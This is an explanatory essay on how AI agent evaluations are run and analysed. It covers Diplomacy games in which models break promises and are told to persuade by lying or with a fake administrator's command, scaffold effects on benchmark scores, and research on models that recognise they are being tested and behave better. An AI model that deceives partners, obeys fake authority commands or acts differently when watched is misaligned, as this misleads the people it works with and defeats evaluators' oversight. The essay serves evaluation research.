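After negotiating, each model writes a private summary for its own later use. In it, the model notes which moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to make them, and rates every other player on a five-point scale from enemy to ally. The harness therefore records promises, stated intentions and orders.

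One game shows why all three are useful. Kimi-K2, playing France, threatened Italy with war unless it withdrew two armies, and Italy complied. France later invaded anyway. In its private diary, Kimi-K2 described moving an army from Tuscany to Rome to disrupt Italy and prepare for further expansion, so the invasion is unlikely to have resulted from a badly written order.

To count broken promises, the researchers had GPT-4o identify the promises in eight games for each of four models. A second copy of GPT-4o then judged whether the models kept them in their next orders. The average share of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. All four models broke between 66% and 76% of their promises to support another player's move, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral.

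Some of these "betrayals" may be mistakes. Support orders are hard to write, and Duffy and colleagues report that general-purpose models often get them wrong. Comparing each broken promise with the private statement of intent could help tell mistakes from deliberate betrayals, but the second judge's instructions included only the promises and the later actions. The reliability check was also weak. Three copies of GPT-4o at different temperatures agreed on 84% of 50 messages, but their agreement measures the judge's consistency rather than its accuracy.

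### Replaying one moment

A record of whole games can't show what would have happened if one message had been different. To find out, researchers can save the game state and every participant's history just before the message, change only the message, and run many continuations from each version of the message.

In the bicycle test, the researcher could save the episode just before the seller's final offer. In half of the continuations, the buyer's last message would mention another bicycle for sale. If the final offers averaged 74 with the remark and 80 without it, the remark lowered the price by 6 in this situation. Everything before the remark is identical in both sets of continuations, so it can't contribute to the difference.

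Duffy and colleagues call their version Critical State Analysis. They replay a single phase of a game 30 to 120 times, which takes about one-eightieth of the tokens needed to play that many full games.

Their persuasion experiment starts from a constructed game position, set in spring 1920, in which all the other players regard Turkey as an enemy. (An appendix to the 2025 version names France instead.) Through the harness, the researchers told the model playing Turkey to improve these relationships by one of six methods: reason, a sincere apology, lying, an appeal to empathy, an appeal to fairness, or a fake administrator's command ordering the recipient to obey. They ran 20 trials of each method with each of three models playing Turkey, while Mistral-Small played everyone else. They counted a success whenever another player stopped rating Turkey as an enemy.

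Lying and apologising worked much better than reason, empathy or fairness, which had little success. Overall, lies succeeded 11% of the time and the fake command 31%. The fake command also shifted ratings more than twice as far as the most successful of the other methods. Without the fake command, GPT-4.1-mini hardly persuaded anyone, while DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better.

These results come from one hostile position and one small recipient model, so they are weak evidence about persuasion in general. The researchers measured ratings after a single round of negotiation, and a player that had just upgraded Turkey from enemy to unfriendly might still have attacked it.

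Duffy and colleagues also used replays to improve the prompts. With Devstral-Small playing every side, more orders succeeded when the prompt repeated the possible moves in a short list. Removing the history of earlier orders also helped, because those orders tended to influence the models.

The researchers then tried to make the models attack more. Mistral-Small initially used 58.9% of its orders to hold a position. Three increasingly blunt prompts, the last of which contained "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE", brought this down to 24.1%. Devstral-Small, playing France, won 9 of 10 games with the bluntest prompt and 3 of 10 with the original. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

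A separate analysis used an emotion classifier to measure aggressive language in 20 whole games per model. Qwen3's messages grew more aggressive during a game, while those of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral-Small stayed mild. For three of the four models, aggression was higher when relationships were worse, with correlations between −0.75 and −0.93. Because these games were not replays from a saved position, the correlations don't show whether bad relationships caused the aggressive messages or the reverse. A researcher could test this by saving one position, changing only the relationship ratings in a model's prompt, and comparing the messages it writes.

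### Successful pairs without a shared shorthand

When two people repeatedly describe the same odd shapes to each other, they usually settle on short names, so "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur" becomes "the dinosaur". *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pairs of language models do the same.

Both players see a board of 20 tangram pieces, but only one of them, the informant, sees which piece is the target. The informant describes it, and the guesser can ask questions before choosing. A correct guess earns a point and swaps the roles, while a wrong one loses two points and the round continues. People click on a piece, which a model can't do, so the controller gives each piece a two-letter label. It sends the informant the board with the target highlighted, sends the guesser the plain board, and ends the session if the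 informant reveals the target's label.

The researchers compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents with 42 human pairs from an earlier study. Both groups did well, with the agents succeeding in 95.0% of rounds and the people in 99.8%, but their conversations were very different.

| | People | GPT-5 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per correct guess, first 20 rounds | 3.93 | 2.03 |
| Turns per correct guess, all rounds | 2.56 | 2.03 |
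| Tokens per turn, approximately | 7 | 59 |
| Content words per round near the end, compared with the start | about 30% | about 90% |

The agents needed fewer turns but used about six times as many words per round. They also failed more often later in the session, when they had more shared history to draw on.

Partners in both groups often used the same words. For the agents, this could mean that each pair had agreed on names, or only that GPT-5 describes a given shape in much the same way to anyone. To tell these apart, Wang and colleagues created artificial pairs by matching rounds from two different pairs that had described the same shape at a similar point in their sessions. The two sides of an artificial pair had experience with the shape but not with each other.

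For people, the odds that a turn contained shared vocabulary were nearly seven times as high in real pairs as in artificial ones. For agents, the average share of such turns was 97.9% in real pairs and 98.2% in artificial ones. The agents' overlap in wording is therefore no evidence that they had developed names with a particular partner.

Long descriptions almost always share some word, which pushes overlap close to 100% and leaves little room for real pairs to score higher. A finer measure of how often words recurred showed a modest difference between real and artificial agent pairs in the middle rounds. Agents also had less opportunity to develop names. Label leaks ended their sessions early, so they referred to each piece 1.7 times per session on average, compared with 3.9 for people. The instructions gave agents no reason to be brief, and the study tested only one model. But by the second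 mention, people had already shortened their descriptions, while agents barely had.

### Comparing two conditions task by task

Suppose a researcher gives a model the same 200 tasks under two conditions, and it passes 120 under condition A and 132 under condition B. The harness records the result of every task, so the researcher can also see which tasks the model passed under only one condition.

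| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 110 | 10 | 120 |
| A fails | 22 | 58 | 80 |
| Total | 132 | 68 | 200 |

B leads by 6 points. If the researcher treats the two sets of results as unrelated, the standard error of that lead is

√(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 200 + 0.66 × 0.34 ÷ 200) ≈ 4.8 points

But the tasks were the same, and 168 of them had the same result both times. Scoring each task as +1 if only B passes, −1 if only A passes and 0 otherwise gives

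√([(10 + 22) ÷ 200 − 0.06²] ÷ 200) ≈ 2.8 points

The 95% confidence interval narrows from [−3.4, 15.4] to [0.5, 11.5] points. B now appears better, though the interval barely excludes zero. An exact test on the 32 tasks where the conditions disagree gives p = 0.050.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired analysis whenever two models answer the same questions, because the same questions tend to be hard for both. The totals alone aren't enough to calculate the paired error. With 120 and 132 passes, it could be anywhere from 1.7 to 6.1 points, depending on how many tasks pass under one condition and fail under the other.

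Miller also warns against counting related questions as independent. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. The same problem affects replays, since 120 continuations from one saved Diplomacy position are not evidence from 120 different positions.

Repeating each task averages out the noise from a model's varying answers, but not the noise from the choice of questions (Wang, 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*). For two models that each pass about half of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that an unpaired comparison needs a gap of 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing the results by problem lowers this to 8 points, and combining pairing with repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

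### Succeeding on average and succeeding every time

Repeated runs also let researchers see differences that an average hides. Suppose model X always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest, while model Y has a 60% chance of solving each task. Both average 60%. Over five attempts at each task, X succeeds every time on 60% of tasks and Y on only about 8% (0.6⁵). But Y solves about 99% of tasks at least once, while X still solves 60%.

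Researchers write pass@k for the chance of at least one success in k attempts and pass^k for the chance that all k succeed. If a task has c successes in m recorded attempts, the estimate of pass^k for that task is

C(c, k) ÷ C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With eight successes in ten attempts, the estimated chance of five successes out of five is 56 ÷ 252, or 22%. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

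In repeated coding runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on average, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. Li and colleagues ran their business tasks 20 times per model and found larger gaps.

| Model | Average success (%) | Estimated chance of 20 successes in 20 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 47.5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4 | 17.6 |
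| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7 | 10.9 |

Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 are 9 points apart in average success rate but 30 points apart in reliability. If Opus had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would almost never succeed 20 times in a row. Its high reliability means it solves many tasks nearly every time and fails others repeatedly. Qwen solved 89.4% of tasks at least once in 20 attempts, so it could solve most tasks, but not dependably.

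Which figure matters depends on the use. A company that lets an agent issue refunds needs it to succeed every time. A programmer who can test several solutions and keep one that works may care more about whether at least one succeeds, but needs a way to recognise the correct solution.

Pairing also works with repeated runs. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares the number of successes on each task under two settings, using a test that ranks the size of the changes. This comparison can detect an improvement from one success to two even if the agent still fails some runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also measures whether an agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources on each attempt. An agent might always complete a refund but check the customer's identity only in some runs, which a company auditing its procedures would want to know.

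### What the log leaves out

Researchers can use the harness to prove that it delivered the floor of 60 to the seller's model, but not that the model used it or what the seller intended. The private summaries in Diplomacy come closest to showing intent, but the harness prompts the model to write them, so an intention stated there is still text that the model produced on request.

Researchers cannot establish from a log that a model's visible reasoning is complete. The log holds what the model wrote, or what its provider chose to pass on, and Ren and colleagues note that a model's internal reasoning may be censored or unavailable. Even uncensored reasoning may omit something that affected the answer. If the seller's reasoning never mentions that the buyer seems to be in a hurry, the seller may have ignored this or used it without writing it down.

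Branching can sometimes expose such an omission. The researcher removes the buyer's remark about being in a hurry and runs the continuations again. If the seller asks for less, the remark affected the price even though it never appeared in the reasoning. If the price stays the same, the researcher has ruled out a large effect of that remark in that situation, but other influences that nobody tested may still be missing from the reasoning.

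## How much of a score comes from the software around the model?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on these games in one agent scaffold and 99.9% in another. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported both scores in the post *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

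ARC Prize calls the two scaffolds the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter harness. They differ in what they keep between requests to the model. In the Standard harness, the model chooses which of its notes to carry forward, but loses its earlier private reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses features of OpenAI's interface to give that reasoning back to the model, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. It also compacts long conversations by replacing the history with a shorter version.

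| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard (%) | Score, Provider Adapter (%) | Cost, Standard (thousands of dollars) | Cost, Provider Adapter (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 49.8 | 23.5 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26.1 | 17.3 |

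The two headline scores come from different effort settings. With both scaffolds at maximum effort, the gap is 36 points. The lower-scoring Standard harness also cost 1.5 to 2.5 times as much as the Provider Adapter at every effort setting. When both scaffolds solved the same game at the same effort, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, well above its best result in the Standard harness. Effort changed its score by 45 points in the Standard harness but only 3 in the Provider Adapter, partly because scores near 100% have little room to rise. Oddly, Astra did twice as well in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with low effort. I suspect that a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in visible text, which it can keep in its notes.

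Scores from different harnesses are easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparable score for Astra is 62.7%.

### What should the scaffold remember?

OpenAI had objected to the official setup before Astra's release. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes the company's investigation of Sol's low score. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so Sol had to figure out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

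OpenAI then ran the public games with retained reasoning and compaction. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about one-sixth as many tokens. OpenAI argues that a test without these features doesn't represent normal use, because it trains its models to work with them and includes them in its own products. Neither feature gives the model outside help with the games, since both return only its own earlier work. But OpenAI is defending its own product, and the 25-point gain doesn't show how much each feature contributed.

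ARC Prize argues that a minimal common interface allows a like-for-like comparison between providers. Its Standard harness supplies everything needed to solve each game and lets the model decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to succeed under these conditions.

Astra's results support both positions. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, compared with Sol's 7.8%, which shows that a better model can overcome much of the handicap. The further rise to 98.6% shows that the handicap was still large. ARC Prize now plans to report both kinds of result, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains the difference.

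Coding tests have produced gaps of a similar size. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects several examples. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs models through shared scaffolds, used a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, a scaffold built for working on code repositories, and 34% in HAL's general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12% between the same two scaffolds. On the full SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

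### Splitting the variance

These examples show that a scaffold can change one model's score. To find out whether it helps every model equally, researchers need to run several models in the same set of scaffolds. They can then write the score of model m in scaffold h as

y(m, h) = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction

The model effect is a model's average score across all scaffolds minus the overall average, and the scaffold effect is a scaffold's average score across all models minus the overall average. The interaction is what remains of a score after subtracting the overall average and both effects. It is zero if a scaffold adds 5 points to every model, but not if the scaffold adds 10 points to one model and nothing to another.

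Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified. H1 is a bare scaffold that keeps the whole history, shows raw error messages and doesn't retry failed tool calls. H2 summarises old steps, looks up relevant ones, and retries after temporary errors. H3 adds self-checks, detects when the model is repeating the same steps, and can return to an earlier state. Each score is the average percentage of tasks solved over two runs.

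| | H1 | H2 | H3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.00 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.17 |
| Average | 53.17 | 58.00 | 63.17 | 58.11 |

The scaffold effects are −4.94, −0.11 and +5.06 points, and the model effects are +0.06, +0.89 and −0.94. Adding the effects for GLM-5.1 and H3 to the overall average gives a predicted score of about 63.2 for that pair. GLM-5.1 scored 65.5 in H3, so the interaction is +2.3 points.

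Squaring the effects and averaging them gives the variance that comes from each source, in squared points:

scaffold = (4.94² + 0.11² + 5.06²) ÷ 3 ≈ 16.7

model = (0.06² + 0.89² + 0.94²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.6

interaction = average of the nine squared interactions ≈ 1.8

The scaffold accounts for 88% of the total of 19.0, the interaction for 9% and the model for 3%. On this measure, the scaffold component is about 30 times as large as the model component.

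The paper's headline ratio is much lower, at 7.8, because it measures something slightly different. For each model, the researchers calculated how much its score varied over the three scaffolds, then averaged the three variances to get 18.48. They did the reverse for each scaffold and got 2.37. When one model moves between scaffolds, its score changes because of both the scaffold effect and the interaction. When one scaffold receives a new model, the score changes because of the model effect and the same interaction. Both averages therefore include it:

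(16.67 + 1.81) ÷ (0.56 + 1.81) = 18.48 ÷ 2.37 ≈ 7.8

In their study of medical agents, Wang and colleagues prove that this holds for any grid with equal numbers of runs. Adding the interaction to both sides moves the ratio towards 1 but can't change which side is larger. The ratio of 7.8 is useful for judging how much a score may move when the scaffold or the model changes, but it doesn't measure how much of the variance comes from the scaffold alone.

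### How much does the choice of models matter?

The grid was likely to show a larger effect for the scaffold than for the model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked three models whose scores on a public coding leaderboard were within 0.8 points of each other, then built three scaffolds to differ in specific ways. If they had added an older model that scored 20 points below the average of the others in every scaffold, the model component would have risen from 0.6 to about 75, while the scaffold component would have stayed at 16.7.

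This happened in the medical study. On questions about long patient histories, Wang and colleagues found that changing the scaffold moved scores more than changing the model across their three main models (a ratio of 1.45), but less across all five (a ratio of 0.64).

Zhang, Xu and colleagues limit their claim to long tasks and models of comparable ability, and say that 7.8 isn't a universal figure. They also acknowledge that scaffolds affect the leaderboard they used to choose comparable models. Without the bare H1, the scaffold component is still 6.7 and the model component 0.3, so the large scaffold effect doesn't depend only on H1.

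The evidence that scaffolds change the ranking of these three models is weaker. Three pairs of models and three pairs of scaffolds give nine chances for two models to swap places, and the paper reports six swaps. Three of these depend on gaps of half a point, or one task in one of the two runs, and the models involved were tied in the first run. The other three depend on gaps of 2 to 5 points, which are also small for a set of 100 tasks.

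The repeat runs also agree surprisingly well, with no pair more than one task apart. In their earlier experiment, Bjarnason and colleagues found a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points between runs on the full 500 tasks, which would correspond to more than 3 points on 100 tasks. The newer models may be more consistent, but it would be worth having another team repeat the grid.

### What larger grids show

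Three other studies tested combinations of models and ready-made scaffolds. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds, including Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Goose. Their 274 general tasks include cleaning sales data and updating business records. A program checks the final files and gives partial credit, or zero if the agent has done something prohibited. Each combination ran once.

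*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. It ran five models in four scaffolds on three sets of command-line tasks, and also tested Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex. It counted one run per task. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used mostly smaller or open models but ran every task four times, with four scaffolds and up to four models on six benchmarks.

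The same calculation on the published scores gives very different results.

| Tasks | Study | Models × scaffolds | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 coding tasks | Zhang, Xu and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 0.6 | 16.7 | 1.8 |
| 274 general work tasks | Yao, Tan and colleagues | 10 × 7 | 27.3 | 5.9 | 19.9 |
| The same, without Qwen3.8-27B | Yao, Tan and colleagues | 9 × 7 | 12.1 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
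| TUA-Bench (general terminal use) | Li, Zhou and colleagues | 5 × 4 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 7.9 |
| ALE-CLI (professional work) | Li, Zhou and colleagues | 5 × 4 | 8.3 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 (hard command-line tasks) | Li, Zhou and colleagues | 5 × 4 | 294.9 | 5.8 | 33.4 |
| VitaBench (customer services) | Zhang, Zhang and colleagues | 4 × 4 | 61.1 | 1.8 | 7.8 |
| LOCA-Bench (planning with long histories) | Zhang, Zhang and colleagues | 4 × 4 | 35.6 | 254.4 | 88.4 |

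The benchmarks score tasks differently, so the figures are best compared within a row. The interaction figures also include chance variation, especially in the two studies with one run per combination. Wang and colleagues ran everything three times, so they could separate chance variation from the interaction. On their medical tasks, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the scaffold for 12%, the interaction for 12% and differences between runs for 18%.

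The last two rows of the table are the most informative because they use the same models and scaffolds. The model matters far more than the scaffold on VitaBench, while on LOCA-Bench it is the other way round. On LOCA-Bench, Codex averaged 57% and the other three scaffolds averaged between 15% and 25%. MiniMax M3's score ranged from 12.7% in Pi to 87.0% in Codex. Whether scaffolds matter more than models therefore depends on the tasks.

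One unusual model can also account for most of the interaction between models and scaffolds. In Harness-Bench, the scores of nine of the ten models varied by 5.0 to 9.5 points across the seven scaffolds, but Qwen3.8-27B's varied by 39.2, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose. Leaving it out cuts the interaction from 19.9 to 2.9.

The studies disagree about whether better models depend less on their scaffold. Yao, Tan and colleagues found that models with higher average scores varied less, with a rank correlation of −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen. But on Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 varied by 27 points over the four shared scaffolds and DeepSeek V4 Pro by only 6. DeepSeek never scored above 10% there, so its scores had little room to vary. A small spread may mean that a model is robust, or only that the tasks are too hard or too easy for it.

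### Do the rankings really reverse?

The clearest example of the scaffold's effect comes from Claude and GPT-6 Astra on the 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, where switching scaffolds turned Claude's lead of 8 percentage points into a deficit of 30. In a scaffold called OpenHands, Claude solved 36 tasks and GPT solved 31. In another called PI, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38.

Claude's lead in OpenHands is five tasks, which could easily be chance. The 38-point change in the gap between the models is much less likely to be chance, since it is about three times its standard error even without pairing the results by task. But it is one of the largest changes among many possible comparisons, so repeating the experiment would probably show a smaller change. The experiment is good evidence that PI suits GPT much better than Claude on these tasks, but weak evidence that Claude is better in OpenHands.

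Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern on 45 coding tasks. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored higher than MiniMax M3 in Codex (36.1% vs. 30.6%) but lower in OpenCode (32.2% vs. 62.8%).

Yao, Tan and colleagues tested whether the benefit of matching each model with its best scaffold carries over to other tasks. They chose each model's scaffold using some of their tasks, then measured the benefit on the rest. Compared with using one scaffold for all models, matching changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points, so most of the apparent advantages in average score didn't carry over for these scaffolds and models. But matching did help agents complete more tasks in full, raising the share with full credit by 2.5 to 2.7 points.

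### Why a scaffold suits one model and not another

Many of the differences come from small details of the tools. In the Goose runs that Yao, Tan and colleagues inspected, Qwen made 69 calls to tools that didn't exist, and in 68 of these it was trying to read a file with a tool named `read` or `read_file`. In Goose, models are meant to read text files through the command line, and other models did so. OpenCode has a tool for reading files, and Qwen made no such errors there.

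PI doesn't put a time limit on commands by default. Li, Zhou and colleagues found 34 runs in which the final command never returned and the agent waited until the episode ran out of time. GPT often avoided this by setting its own limit, which it did for 56 to 67% of its PI commands.

The same defect can therefore end a run in one scaffold and only briefly delay it in another. In one task, Kimi K3 had to move text in an image and started the image editor GIMP without telling it to quit. In PI, the command blocked the agent until the 40-minute deadline. In openJiuwen, another scaffold, the command timed out after 300 seconds. Kimi then identified the problem, found that GIMP had already saved the picture, and passed the task. The PI run doesn't show whether Kimi would have recovered, because Kimi received no sign of the problem before the deadline.

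openJiuwen gave Kimi its best score on all three of the study's benchmarks. However, openJiuwen is a framework for building agents, and the researchers had to assemble this one themselves. On two of the benchmarks, they also made it tell the model how much time was left before each call. Some of its advantage may come from that addition.

Scaffolds can also affect whether an agent delivers an answer. Wang and colleagues measured the answer rate separately from the quality of the answers on two kinds of medical task. In nine of ten comparisons, the answer rate varied more between scaffolds than the scores did on questions that every scaffold had answered. A better submission step might fix missing answers, but it wouldn't correct wrong ones.

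An agent may finish every run normally and still score badly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues ran Kimi K2.7 on ClawMark, a set of simulated workflows that last several days. In Codex, every run ended normally with a result the scorer could read, but the average score was 12%. In OpenCode, only 88% of runs ended that way, but the average score was 70%.

To find out which part of a scaffold causes a difference, researchers have to change one part at a time. Wang and colleagues tested the summarising of old history in MH-Lab under a deliberately tight context limit. When they switched it off, Qwen3.6-35B's success rate on browser tasks fell by 39 percentage points, because the history outgrew the limit in 67 of 72 episodes. Its success rate on medical calculations hardly changed. The ready-made scaffolds, with their normal limits, summarised history in only 2 to 5% of episodes, so summarising can't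 explain much of the difference between them.

### Three ways to report a comparison

Researchers can compare models by running them all in one scaffold, which shows which model does best with a given set of tools, memory and instructions. The Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 works this way, and Epoch AI recommends a simple scaffold called mini-SWE-agent for the same purpose. The ranking applies only to the scaffold used, which may still favor some models. If researchers improve a scaffold while testing it with one model, they may tune it to that model's behavior. They should therefore finalize the scaffold before comparing scores, or tune it with models that are not in the comparison.

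Someone choosing a product can instead test each model in its own company's scaffold. This shows which complete system works best, but not whether the model or the scaffold is responsible. The comparison should also include costs. A company's own scaffold isn't always the best one for its model. In Li, Zhou and colleagues' tests, Claude scored highest with Claude Code on two benchmarks, but on Terminal-Bench 4 it scored 8 points higher with OpenHands than with Claude Code. GPT never scored highest with Codex, although the gaps were only 2 to 5 points. A buyer who can choose the scaffold separately should test some alternatives.

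The third option is a grid, which tests at least two models with each of at least two scaffolds. It shows how much a score depends on the model, the scaffold and the interaction between them. With several runs of each combination, researchers can estimate how much of the interaction is chance. Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend reporting the variances together with the number of ranking reversals. I would add a confidence interval for each gap, so that a half-point reversal doesn't count as much as a 30-point one. Their grid cost about $216 in model calls, but a full grid on ARC-AGI-3 at Astra's prices would cost far more.

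A team can publish more than one of these reports, as ARC Prize now does, as long as it doesn't compare one model's score from the common scaffold with another's from a native one.

### What a Harness Card discloses

All three reports need to describe the scaffold in more detail than its name and version. Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a Harness Card with seven headings. The last column lists some of the entries for H3, their most elaborate scaffold.

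| Heading | What to disclose | H3 |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Working environment, network and file access, limits on steps and time | Docker container, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
| Tool | Tools, how the scaffold describes them, and the form of error messages | Only tools relevant to the task, short descriptions, structured errors |
| Context | Maximum length, what gets summarised or retrieved, and any lasting memory | 32,000 tokens, summaries of old steps, five retrieved passages |
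| Scheduling | Rules for retrying, stopping, delegating and going back | Three attempts, return by up to three saved states |
| Observability | Logs and saved states that others can inspect | Full logs, last ten saved states |
| Verification | Checks on the model's output and on the finished work | Self-checks, full output validation, detection of repeated actions |
| Governance | Permissions, handling of secrets, and points where a person must approve | A list of permitted tools |

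For Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, the important difference would appear under Context, where one card would list notes chosen by the model and the other retained reasoning and compaction. For Kimi's GIMP task, the important difference would be the time limit, which would appear under Execution.

A card shows where two scaffolds differ, but not which difference changed the score. H2 and H3 differ under several headings, so even complete cards for both wouldn't show how much of H3's advantage comes from self-checks and how much from returning to a saved state. Some entries also have to remain incomplete. For example, ARC Prize can disclose that the Provider Adapter keeps Astra's private reasoning, but it can't publish that reasoning or check what OpenAI's compaction leaves out.

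## What if a model recognises the test or acts outside it?

The seller in the bicycle test might keep to its floor only because it has worked out that the sale isn't real. Researchers could then conclude little about how it would bargain for a real customer. Outside control can also fail if a participant acts outside the test, for example if the seller's agent opens the file that holds the buyer's limit or changes its own score.

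### What models notice and what they write

Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. They can look for it in the model's text, behaviour or internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared text and internal activity in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters.

They began with 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. For each prompt, they recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the last token. The average difference within the pairs gave a direction v. A new prompt x then gets the score

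s(x) = a(x) · v

where a(x) is the list of activations for that prompt. A higher score means that the activations look more like those for a real user.

The researchers tried this probe on 100 real user messages and 100 prompts from the honesty benchmark MASK. In every model, the probe on at least one layer ranked a random real message above a random test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

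The models rarely mentioned a test. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 replies to MASK prompts from each model and used GPT-5.4 to check them for signs that the model knew it was being tested. It found no signs in at least 93.9% of each model's replies and clear signs in at most 0.2%. The probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the reply would mention testing.

The 70% figure comes from each model's best layer, and some layers did worse than guessing. MASK prompts also differ from ordinary messages in topic and style, so the probe may partly be detecting those differences. But when the team pushed the activations towards the "evaluator" side, three models (Qwen3-8B and two Olmo models) mentioned testing more often, so the direction has some connection with awareness.

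A model can also recognise a test and act on that without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that other researchers trained to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, during evaluations but not in real use. If the model adds the hints without mentioning a test in its reasoning, it has probably recognised the test silently.

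Summaries of a model's reasoning can also omit signs that it recognised the test. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values influence their answers, Claude Opus 4.8's raw reasoning showed more evaluation awareness than the summaries of it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found extremely few mentions of testing in its experiments, but says it is still likely that models are sometimes aware of being tested without writing it down.

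### Does recognition change behaviour?

*Value Leakage* added a sentence to every user prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. Almost all the models then mentioned testing more often and showed less bias, in many cases much less. But the sentence also hinted that the model should watch its behaviour. A control prompt that asked for care without mentioning a test would help separate the two effects.

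Other experiments found effects of different sizes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites two studies. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that adding or removing thoughts about testing in a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar changes in open reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, which may explain the difference.

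If recognition does improve behaviour, a test will understate how often a model misbehaves. Suppose a model breaks an instruction in 10% of episodes when it doesn't recognise the test and 2% when it does. If it recognises the test in half the episodes, researchers will measure 6%. Dropping the episodes in which the model mentions testing hardly helps if it usually recognises a test without saying so. If it mentions only a tenth of the tests it recognises, dropping those episodes raises the measured rate from 6% to 6.2%.

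Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that refused to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

### Clues in the harness

A model can recognise a test from details that would be odd in real use, such as a shop with only one bicycle, a database with no old records, or a file called `seller_floor_60`. If an auditing model invents the tool results, contradictions between them can also reveal the test.

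To find out which details matter, researchers can vary them and count how often models mention testing. *Propensity Inference* (2026) did this with Claude 4.5 models, varying features such as the amount of incidental material, whether anyone oversaw the model's actions, and whether the model faced replacement. It expresses each effect as an odds ratio. For example, if a model mentions a test in 10 of 100 episodes with a sparse workspace and 5 of 100 with a fuller one, the odds ratio is

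(5 ÷ 95) ÷ (10 ÷ 90) ≈ 0.47

so the extra material has roughly halved the odds. This method still misses silent recognition.

Researchers can also measure realism by having a judge compare test transcripts with real ones, as Lim and Neo did with their coding sessions. But the judge may overlook a clue that the tested model notices. They can instead pause an episode and ask a copy of the tested model whether its situation is real, although the answer may depend on how they ask. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm 13% of the time when asked directly, and 27% when the question came with a promise that its operators wouldn't read the answer.

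### When the model takes the real world for a test

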